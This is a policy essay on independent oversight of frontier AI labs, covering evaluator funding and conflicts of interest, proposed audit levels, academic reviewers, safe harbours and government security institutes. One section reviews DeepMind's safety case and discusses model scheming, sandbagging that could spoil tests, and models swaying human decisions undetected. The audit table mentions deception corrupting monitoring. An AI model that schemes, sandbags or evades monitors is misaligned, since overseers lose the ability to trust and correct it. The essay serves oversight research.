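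A complete safety plan covers more than any one of these specialists does. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a lead auditor who would hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. Otherwise, a biology team and a security team could each do good work while nobody checked how the two subjects affect each other.

Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. The forum had twelve members by November 2026. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. For example, evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, and their pay must not depend on the result.

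### Fees and donations

An evaluator that depends on fees has a reason to please its clients. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that the company generally asks for a fair market price but refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. The norms also bar the company from taking other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and anyone with a financial interest in a lab must stay out of that lab's evaluation. These rules prevent a lab from paying for a particular result, but Apollo could still worry that a harsh report would lose it the next contract.

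Having many clients would reduce that worry. In other fields, regulators and professional bodies often become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that earned the same from each client would need at least eleven clients to keep each below 10%. Only twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, so a firm that specialised in frontier AI would have to work for nearly all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher in this field, or that auditors could take on clients outside it.

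METR avoids the problem by taking no money from AI companies. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also gets money from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

METR used to be less strict about donations from AI lab employees. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to these donations as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by lab employees or at their direction, so an employee can't ask a charitable fund to send the money instead. The rule doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares in a lab.

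METR has enough money despite the ban. Donors committed about $71 million in six months of 2026. By comparison, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported about $17 million for the organisation's part in a joint project with the research institute RAND.

However, donors can have their own interests. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR names many of its supporters, but the list doesn't show which of them have such stakes. A donor who owned part of a lab would have less direct influence than a paying client, but readers would still want to know about the stake.

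### Free model use and future access

METR could probably afford to replace the free credits it gets from labs, but labs also decide how much an evaluator may use their models. A low limit on requests can make a thorough test impossible, even for an evaluator willing to pay.

The labs' cooperation would be harder to replace. Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test their products after release, but it would lose most of the evidence that makes its reviews useful.

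METR can refuse a lab's money, but it still depends on the lab to invite it back. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers no, partly for this reason and partly because METR has too few staff and is not meaningfully independent. In September 2026, Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges replied that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

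The comparison with bank supervision breaks down because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for writing a critical report. But a reviewer without legal powers can still find mistakes and publish them, as METR has done, so SE Gyges's flat "no" goes too far. METR's access is useful while Anthropic allows it, but the public can't rely on it in a crisis.

### Staff moves and social circles

People move easily between labs and the organisations that check them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Guidelight, whose chief executive used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. These moves help evaluators because former lab staff know which records to ask for and which reassuring answers to doubt. But a former employee may own shares in the lab or be reluctant to criticise a system that friends built.

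An evaluator who might want a job at an AI company next year also has a personal reason to be agreeable, even if their organisation takes no fees. Barnes wrote that soaring pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit.

According to Bak-Coleman, the employment check in AEF-1 misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He gives the hypothetical example of a man who co-founds a lab with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the lab, and his charity funds the evaluator. During an evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. The example is exaggerated, but each part could happen separately.

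Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and auditors in either direction. Because experts are scarce, they suggest a compromise that lets recent lab employees do narrow technical work on an audit as subcontractors but not lead it. Auditors could then still use their knowledge, though a lead auditor who understood less than these subcontractors did might defer to them.

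Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk. Such shared beliefs could bias a reviewer differently from friendships with lab staff, which might make the reviewer too gentle. A strong prior belief in catastrophe might instead make the same reviewer too alarmed, or inattentive to more ordinary harms.

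METR's published conflict policy commits it to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in the relevant report. Readers can then give a conclusion less weight, but they can't know how much less. For example, a reader who learns that METR shares a building with lab staff can't tell whether this softened the report's criticism. For close relationships, it is better to keep the person off the assessment, and Apollo's rule on financial interests could be extended to cover them.

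### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues wanted to turn this small, informal field into a profession. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) when the paper came out. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), his case is that AI companies should not "grade their own homework".

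The proposed auditors would verify what a company says about its safety and security. They would also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, because a company that promises very little could easily keep its promises. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Auditors would study the company's models, its decision-making and its use of computing hardware.

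The four levels of assurance mentioned earlier, which the paper calls AI Assurance Levels (AALs), also differ in who does the audit and what it could conclude:

| Level | Work involved | Who does it | Example of a conclusion | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, relying heavily on company statements | One organisation or a small team | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
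| AAL-2: moderate | At least several months, with interviews and extensive internal documents | Accredited organisations with varied income and cooling-off periods | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and staff followed the release procedure | Hidden training runs and faults in areas not sampled |
| AAL-3: high | Several years, with authority to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors, with an oversight body that reads their full reports | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
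| AAL-4: very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | The company is complying, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 pilot review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits, a broad use of the word "audit". They expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026 and thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They intend AAL-4 for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

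The rules on independence also become stricter at each level. The requirement that someone other than the company pay the auditor starts at AAL-3. At the two levels the paper recommends for now, a lab could still choose and pay its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest from the first contract.

To qualify, auditors would need basic training in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add specialist certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company being audited, and everyone else on the audit would have to disclose any shares they held. An auditor could not also build a large consulting business with the same client.

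### Lessons from Boeing and Enron

Several of these rules respond to failures in other industries. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the aircraft's parts. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. A lab's internal safety team has a similar problem when it must tell its managers to delay a release.

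The energy company Enron paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a critical audit could have put both fees at risk. Some of the consulting also meant that the firm audited work it had helped to design. METR has faced a mild version of this second problem, though without the fees, when it reviewed reports after commenting on the drafts.

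Brundage and colleagues also warn that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Many investors still assume that a clean audit rules it out. The assurance levels are partly meant to prevent this misunderstanding by making auditors state what they could have missed.

Product testing is a more encouraging example. Manufacturers put the mark of Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, on about 22 billion products a year, partly because buyers trust it. But governments have often had to require tests before every company in an industry took part. AI labs also differ from these manufacturers in that some of their riskiest systems never go on sale.

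### What AVERI has done since

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described the institute as a think tank that wants to make outside auditing "effective and universal". It designs and promotes audits. The Decoder reported that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies who, Brundage said, "know where the bodies are buried". METR would have to refuse donations from those employees. The conflict of interest is less direct for a think tank than for an organisation that assesses the donors' employers, but AVERI still helps write the rules those employers may have to follow.

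In *Scaling Laws*, an April interview published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's argument that auditors should examine whole companies instead of individual models. AVERI was a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum. In a November open letter on the conditions for embedded evaluators, the forum asked companies to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman used that phrase to criticise the forum itself, because many of its members share funders, staff and board members.

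There has been little visible progress on how auditors are paid. The January paper called for some movement by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which auditors don't depend on the companies they audit. In October, Anthropic said there was still no settled way to fund embedded evaluators.

### How choosing the reviewer rewards leniency

When labs choose their own evaluators, they can drive out strict ones without asking anyone to change a finding. Suppose ten labs use a strict evaluator that reports a serious problem in half its reviews, and ten use a lenient one that reports one in a tenth. Any lab that gets a bad report switches to the other evaluator for its next review. After one round, the strict evaluator has lost five clients and gained one, so it has six. In the long run, it has about three of the twenty labs as clients. Both evaluators have been honest by their own standards,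 but most published reviews now come from the lenient one.

Real labs don't always behave like this. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May 2026 and was studying the company from the inside by August. A lab with a sound plan may even prefer a strict reviewer, because that reviewer's approval is worth more. But the approval is only worth more if customers and the public can tell strict reviewers from lenient ones. When a lab redacts most of the evidence, they have to judge reviewers by reputation, which a new evaluator doesn't have.

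Customers and insurers could change the incentives by demanding audits. Insurers that will pay for the damage have a reason to want an accurate audit, but customers who only need a certificate may be happy with the cheapest one.

A lab can also penalise an evaluator without openly dismissing it, by letting an agreement expire, offering a shorter visit next time or answering questions more slowly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a penalty from an ordinary scheduling problem.

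### Comparing the remedies

If someone other than the lab assigned reviewers, labs could not choose lenient ones. In the example, random assignment would give the strict evaluator half of all the reviews, however many problems it found. Labs would need a right to object to a reviewer with a real conflict of interest or poor security, but the number of objections would have to be limited. The main practical obstacle is the small number of experts. If the only choice were between two biology teams that both hoped for work at the same lab, choosing at random would do little to protect the public.

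With pooled funding, a regulator or industry body could collect a levy from all labs and pay the auditors from it, so an auditor's next fee would not depend on its report. At the paper's rough price of $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, one a year for each of twelve companies would cost at least $12 million, about a sixth of what METR raised in six months. But pooled funding would do little for independence if labs could still decide which auditors get access. METR already works without fees and still worries about losing access.

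Accreditation could make it risky for auditors to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies, with powers to inspect audits and withdraw credentials. The new body could give a second team the same access as the first and see whether they reached the same conclusion. This would be expensive, and the body would need to see confidential evidence. The US body has also complained repeatedly about auditors who tick boxes and miss larger problems, so inspectors would have to look at the auditor's judgement as well as the paperwork.

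Liability would allow people harmed by a negligent audit to sue the auditor. That would penalise careless approval, but a small nonprofit could not pay the damages from a major disaster, and might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. A lab might also sue over a critical report that hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, designed so that the lab and the auditor don't both escape responsibility.

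Assignment seems the most important of the four because it directly addresses how reviewers are selected, but it also needs guaranteed access. An assigned reviewer whom the lab can shut out after the first bad report is not much better off than one the lab chose. Pooled funding would then protect the reviewer's income, and inspections would catch assigned reviewers who became lazy.

Labs could adopt part of this without a law. They could give reviewers access for a fixed period, such as two years, publish the reason for any early end, and let someone outside management choose the successor. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction by making its choice of formal external reviewers subject to approval by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company, but Anthropic still draws up the list of candidates.

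## University researchers

A university pays its academics whether or not a lab likes their findings, so a professor with a permanent post can criticise a company even though it may never invite them back. Academics also expect to criticise strangers' work in print and to have their own work criticised.

Several problems in labs' safety plans fall within established academic fields. A survey researcher could have warned Anthropic that following up with the employees who gave worrying answers might bias its results. A biologist can judge whether a test of laboratory skill resembles laboratory work, and a lawyer can work out what a promise in a safety framework commits the company to. Safety engineers have spent decades arguing about whether aircraft and nuclear plants are safe enough, which is close to what labs attempt in a safety case.

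### What gets in the way

Universities are slow to sign contracts. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Export control compliance for research projects* requires a check of all research for terms that could cause legal trouble, including limits on publication. According to the University of Rochester's *Export Controls Information*, such limits are sometimes very difficult to negotiate out of an agreement and may stop a project. A lab that wants comments within two weeks will probably ask reviewers outside universities.

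Academics also have little computing power of their own, and labs' standard offers don't add much. The Future of Life Institute lists an Anthropic programme that usually gives researchers $1,000 in credits for running its models, and an OpenAI programme that gives up to $1,000. METR used about 400 times as much in the Hugging Face investigation.

Larger grants can create a conflict of interest, because a professor who hopes for another grant from a lab has some of the same reasons to soften criticism as an evaluator who hopes for another contract. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. A fund like this at least places another organisation between the company and the researchers.

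Confidentiality is also a problem for students, who do much of the work in many research groups and need publications to graduate and find jobs. Harvard doesn't let them join projects whose restrictions may delay their degrees. A professor who signs a strict NDA may therefore have to do the review without most of the group.

### Publication rules and export controls

Many universities refuse terms that evaluation organisations have accepted. Harvard University's *Openness in Research* (2014) rules out giving a sponsor approval over publications. It also rules out contracts that stop the university from disclosing the results, the type of research, the other party's identity or the contract's existence. A Harvard team could not normally have offered companies the option to withdraw without public disclosure, as METR did in early 2026.

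Ordinary NDA wording can conflict with university rules. The University of Southern California requires a special exception for a clause that forbids disclosing any information or results without the sponsor's written approval (USC, 2022). The University of California's guidance, *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information*, forbids employees to accept publication limits, even in a verbal side agreement.

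Universities let sponsors read drafts for a short time before publication. Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011) allows a sponsor 30 days, plus another 30 if necessary, to comment and to look for patentable material or its own confidential information. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* allows 60 days, or 90 if the university and sponsor also need to consider patents. After that, the researchers can publish.

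Harvard's policy doesn't let the sponsor demand changes, but the researcher must remove confidential information that an earlier agreement protects. This is easy in most sponsored research. A chemist, for example, can report how well a catalyst works without giving the company's recipe. But in a review of a safety plan, the confidential information may be the result itself. In the earlier example, the lab could claim that the nine-day gap in monitoring is confidential, even if the reviewer considers it the main finding. A broad definition of confidential information could therefore give the lab much of the power of a veto, even at a university that forbids vetoes.

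US export controls give universities a legal reason to resist restrictions on publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the main rules on commercial technology. Its *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts technology and software that result from "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons, though they can still let a sponsor review the draft solely to prevent the accidental release of proprietary information it supplied.

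Several of METR's agreements would probably have failed that test, including those that gave Anthropic a veto and the one that let OpenAI redact facts the investigators had discovered themselves. A lab's informal promise not to use such powers might not help, and a researcher's private promise to respect them could do harm. Florida International University's guidance, *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, says researchers must not accept publication restrictions "explicitly or unofficially".

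The research is still legal without the exemption, but the export rules apply to any results within their scope, and the university may need a licence to share some of them. Telling a foreign colleague in the same building can count as an export, which is awkward for a computer science department with students from many countries. Details of how to train an advanced model might raise an issue, but a finding about how a lab's managers approve releases probably wouldn't. The exemption never covers controlled technology that the lab gives the researchers. If the publication restrictions later expire, the results can qualify for the exemption again.

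### DeepMind's safety case, reviewed from public text

Outsiders can avoid these contracts by reviewing what a lab has already published. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines that argument.

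Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, is the only one of the seven authors who lists a university. Bloomfield and five others belong to the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and the seventh, Henry Papadatos, is at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which is roughly four months of full-time work for one person.

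DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It cited tests suggesting that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Lacking either would be enough to prevent such harm, so the argument could hold even if DeepMind were wrong about one of them.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped to develop for examining safety cases. They separated the case into claims, the arguments that connect them and the supporting evidence, then searched for "defeaters", specific reasons a step might fail. Under this method, a case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it, so that the first objections would not influence everyone else's. The team then mapped the system, worked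 out ways it could cause harm, checked the cited literature and wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that DeepMind had not shown the model to be safe.

The most damaging objection was to the first step, where DeepMind assumed that people under normal workplace oversight could not cause severe harm unless they were exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. In each case, ordinary checks let a single harmful change through without anyone having to hide it.

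The CrowdStrike example is strong, but the Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. They had to choose a figure because DeepMind's paper didn't define the term. Both cases were also accidents. To cause such damage deliberately, a model would still need access to the right system and a change that passed inspection, but it might need to deceive people only once.

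DeepMind labelled its evidence about oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees. They argued that AI agents differ from employees because agents work faster and can produce more than people have time to check. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

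The tests of Gemini itself gave moderate support to the claim that it performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but the reviewers thought these tests gave only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which could spoil both sets of tests. The reviewers also mapped eleven parts of a working AI system, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and concluded that the tests had covered only the language model.

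They also pointed out that safety engineers often want the chance of a catastrophic failure to be about one in a billion. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a tester would need around three billion independent, realistic trials without a failure. No lab could do that with prompts alone. This is a good argument for also using other kinds of evidence, but nobody has yet shown that any method could achieve such confidence for a large language model.

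The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as exploratory research. They judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision, and many of their criticisms would be less serious for a research paper. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, which tools the model would have, or who would check its work. DeepMind might have had a log of hazards and a formal estimate of the remaining risk, but neither appeared with the paper.

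Mary Phuong of DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. It does not appear to have replied publicly. The reviewers said that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

It is less clear how much Assurance 2.0 itself contributed. Team members, especially those with more experience of AI and safety engineering, had already raised many of the concerns when they first read the paper. Two reviewers who formally weighed the evidence found the exercise useful for their own thinking but its output "not directly useful". A few experienced readers might have found most of the problems much faster, though the method probably helped the team explain them and check that it had missed nothing obvious.

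### Scoring twelve frameworks

Public documents are a better basis for judging what a company has promised. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. All six authors did the work at SaferAI, so this too came from outside the universities, but academics could do the same without an NDA or access to a model.

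The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A researcher scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and colleagues checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company or critic can dispute any of them.

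Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Hardly any described a way to look for dangers they hadn't already thought of.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. A company would score 54% if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. That figure may be more useful, because a lab can't easily dismiss a commitment as impractical when a competitor has already made it.

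A company can score well and still have a bad plan. It might promise an outside audit and then choose a weak auditor, or set precise thresholds that are far too high. It might also ignore its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing to share its evaluation results. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped the technology company G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores for Anthropic predate the February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

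These public reviews are less independent of one another than they look. Papadatos worked on both the DeepMind review and the scoring, and the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, although its own panel chose the grades. If SaferAI's criteria leave something out, every review that uses them may leave it out too. University groups with a different background could help by choosing their own questions.

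### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Academics can also test released models and compare the results with a lab's claims, but doing so may get them banned or sued. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that none of the seven developers studied offered comprehensive protection. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre of MIT said researchers also feared losing the chance of a job at the companies.

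Charnock and colleagues propose promising embedded reviewers legal protection, or safe harbour, which could also cover academics who have no contract with a lab. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. The report compared the idea to the protection that outside security testers already have. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to US policymakers, arguing that the implied threat of a ban discouraged safety research. Labs can promise in their own terms of service not to retaliate, without waiting for legislation. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, anyone who stole or misused sensitive data would lose this protection.

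In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that companies can adopt to protect researchers who test their AI systems. The text covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and HackerOne offers it to its customers, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through HackerOne, while OpenAI uses a rival, Bugcrowd. It is unclear whether any leading lab has adopted the new wording.

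Researchers who find a flaw also need to know whom to tell, especially if it affects several companies' models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, proposed a standard report form and a central body to pass reports on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Some researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

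Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields that can send one report to several developers and incident databases. They consulted 49 experts and developed it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. The form has had more uptake than the safe harbours, but helping to design it doesn't oblige a lab to fix the problems people report through it.

Neither idea gives academics access to a lab's records, so they could show that a public model's filter fails but could not determine whether an unreleased model has the same fault.

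### Ways to bring academics in

Hiring an academic as an individual consultant is probably the quickest way to get confidential advice. OpenAI consulted the computer scientist Daniel Kang in its gpt-oss review. A consultant may avoid the university's contract office but loses the help of its lawyers, and usually can't involve students or use the work in a thesis. It is important to agree beforehand that the consulting is separate from university research, because of rules such as the University of California's. Like other advisers, the consultant should keep the right to publish their own account of the job.

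An expert panel spreads the work and makes the result depend less on one person. Six of the seven people who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's July index hold university posts. The panel received the evidence on 3 June, already sorted by subject, and members graded only the subjects they knew. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers to be frank but hides how far they disagreed. The graders worked from public documents and survey answers, and four of the nine companies didn't return the survey. A lab could show a similar panel its unredacted risk report and let the members publish their reasons.

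Secure research visits would suit questions that take months to answer. The academic would read sensitive records at the lab and take away only their own analysis. Some university rules already allow this. The University System of New Hampshire's *Openness, Access, and Participation in Research and Scholarly Activities* lets researchers accept a sponsor's conditions on who may enter its site, provided nobody expects to restrict the results as well. It also requires the sponsor to label proprietary material before handing it over.

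Labelling confidential material in advance would prevent much of the argument about what is confidential, since the lab could not declare a fact secret after seeing the reviewer's conclusions. The lab could then have Harvard's 30 days to check the draft, and would have to identify the sentences that disclose labelled material. The agreement should also state that the reviewer's judgement of whether a safety claim holds is a research result, which the lab can't label. Universities and labs could negotiate these terms once and reuse them, so that a professor asked to review a new risk report wouldn't have to negotiate a contract first.

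## AI security institutes

An outside reviewer may be unable to judge some of a lab's claims even with all of the lab's records. For example, a safety plan might conclude that a model would give a hostile state's hackers little extra help in attacking a power grid. To check that, a reviewer has to know what those hackers can already do, and much of that information is classified. Governments have it, and since 2023 several have set up institutes to test advanced AI. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 the US centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

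### Mandates and voluntary agreements

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 narrowed its remit and renamed it. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years. It has no role in approving models or safety plans.

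The US centre is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples do not include loss of control, the subject of most of METR's reviews. The centre also assesses foreign AI systems and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so it partly advocates for the industry whose products it tests.

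CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the centre had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan. The agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards.

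NIST's announcement was about models and did not mention safety frameworks or risk reports. It also did not specify who may publish the results or what happens if the centre thinks a lab should not release a model.

The UK government has published general, legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with several labs, but the detailed terms on which its institute tests unreleased models do not appear to be public. Neither body can force a lab to hand anything over or stop a release, unlike the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers over developers.

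### The American early-access scheme

The US government created a second way to get access to unreleased models in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They work with the government to choose those partners.

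Thirty days contain about 21 business days, so a lab that offered the full period would just meet the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a lab could offer only a week.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval process, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. There were signs of this by July, when *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab that needs government contracts may find it hard to refuse a request, even if it is not legally binding.

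Outsiders know little about how the scheme works in practice. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Readers can compare OpenAI's published definition of a Critical cyber capability with its announcement about Astra, but the threshold for a covered model is classified, so nobody outside government can check the NSA's decisions against it.

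This secrecy makes errors harder to find. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu points out that the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff already work in secure facilities. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers, but they are funded by the Pentagon, which also oversees the NSA. Their assessors might catch a technical mistake, but they would be poorly placed to resist pressure from the Pentagon.

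### How the UK institute lost access and got it back

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) draws on reports by Politico and Bloomberg, to which a British official confirmed the request. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a plausible reason for the US to test first, since a model that is good at hacking could expose weaknesses in government networks.

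Anthropic appears to have complied and did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for testing.

The administration reversed its decision within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Neither the White House nor the two labs had commented when the news broke.

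The UK institute had depended on the labs' goodwill from the start, but this episode showed that it also depended on the US government's. It lost access to a model because of a policy that neither it nor Anthropic had made. A nonprofit such as METR can also lose access, but usually because a lab decides to end it. Any safety plan that relies on the institute's pre-release tests needs a fallback in case another government objects.

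### What a state can bring to a review

Classified threat information matters most when a plan makes assumptions about an attacker. A lab might write that its security would stop criminals but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service. An outside reviewer can note the gap, but an institute with cleared staff can ask intelligence officers whether any foreign service is trying to steal models, how that service operates and how long the lab's defences would hold. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK institute, told the Guardian in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. His statement, which Butcher quotes, gives no evidence, so the public has to take it on trust, as with much of what officials know.

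Institutes can also call on specialists from the rest of government. In the US, evaluators from several agencies can join a test, and a taskforce of national security experts called TRAINS gives regular feedback. NIST's agreements allow testing in classified environments. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, is one of the centre's partners. No university could openly recruit a group with the same knowledge, and a nonprofit that did so could not legally store the group's notes.

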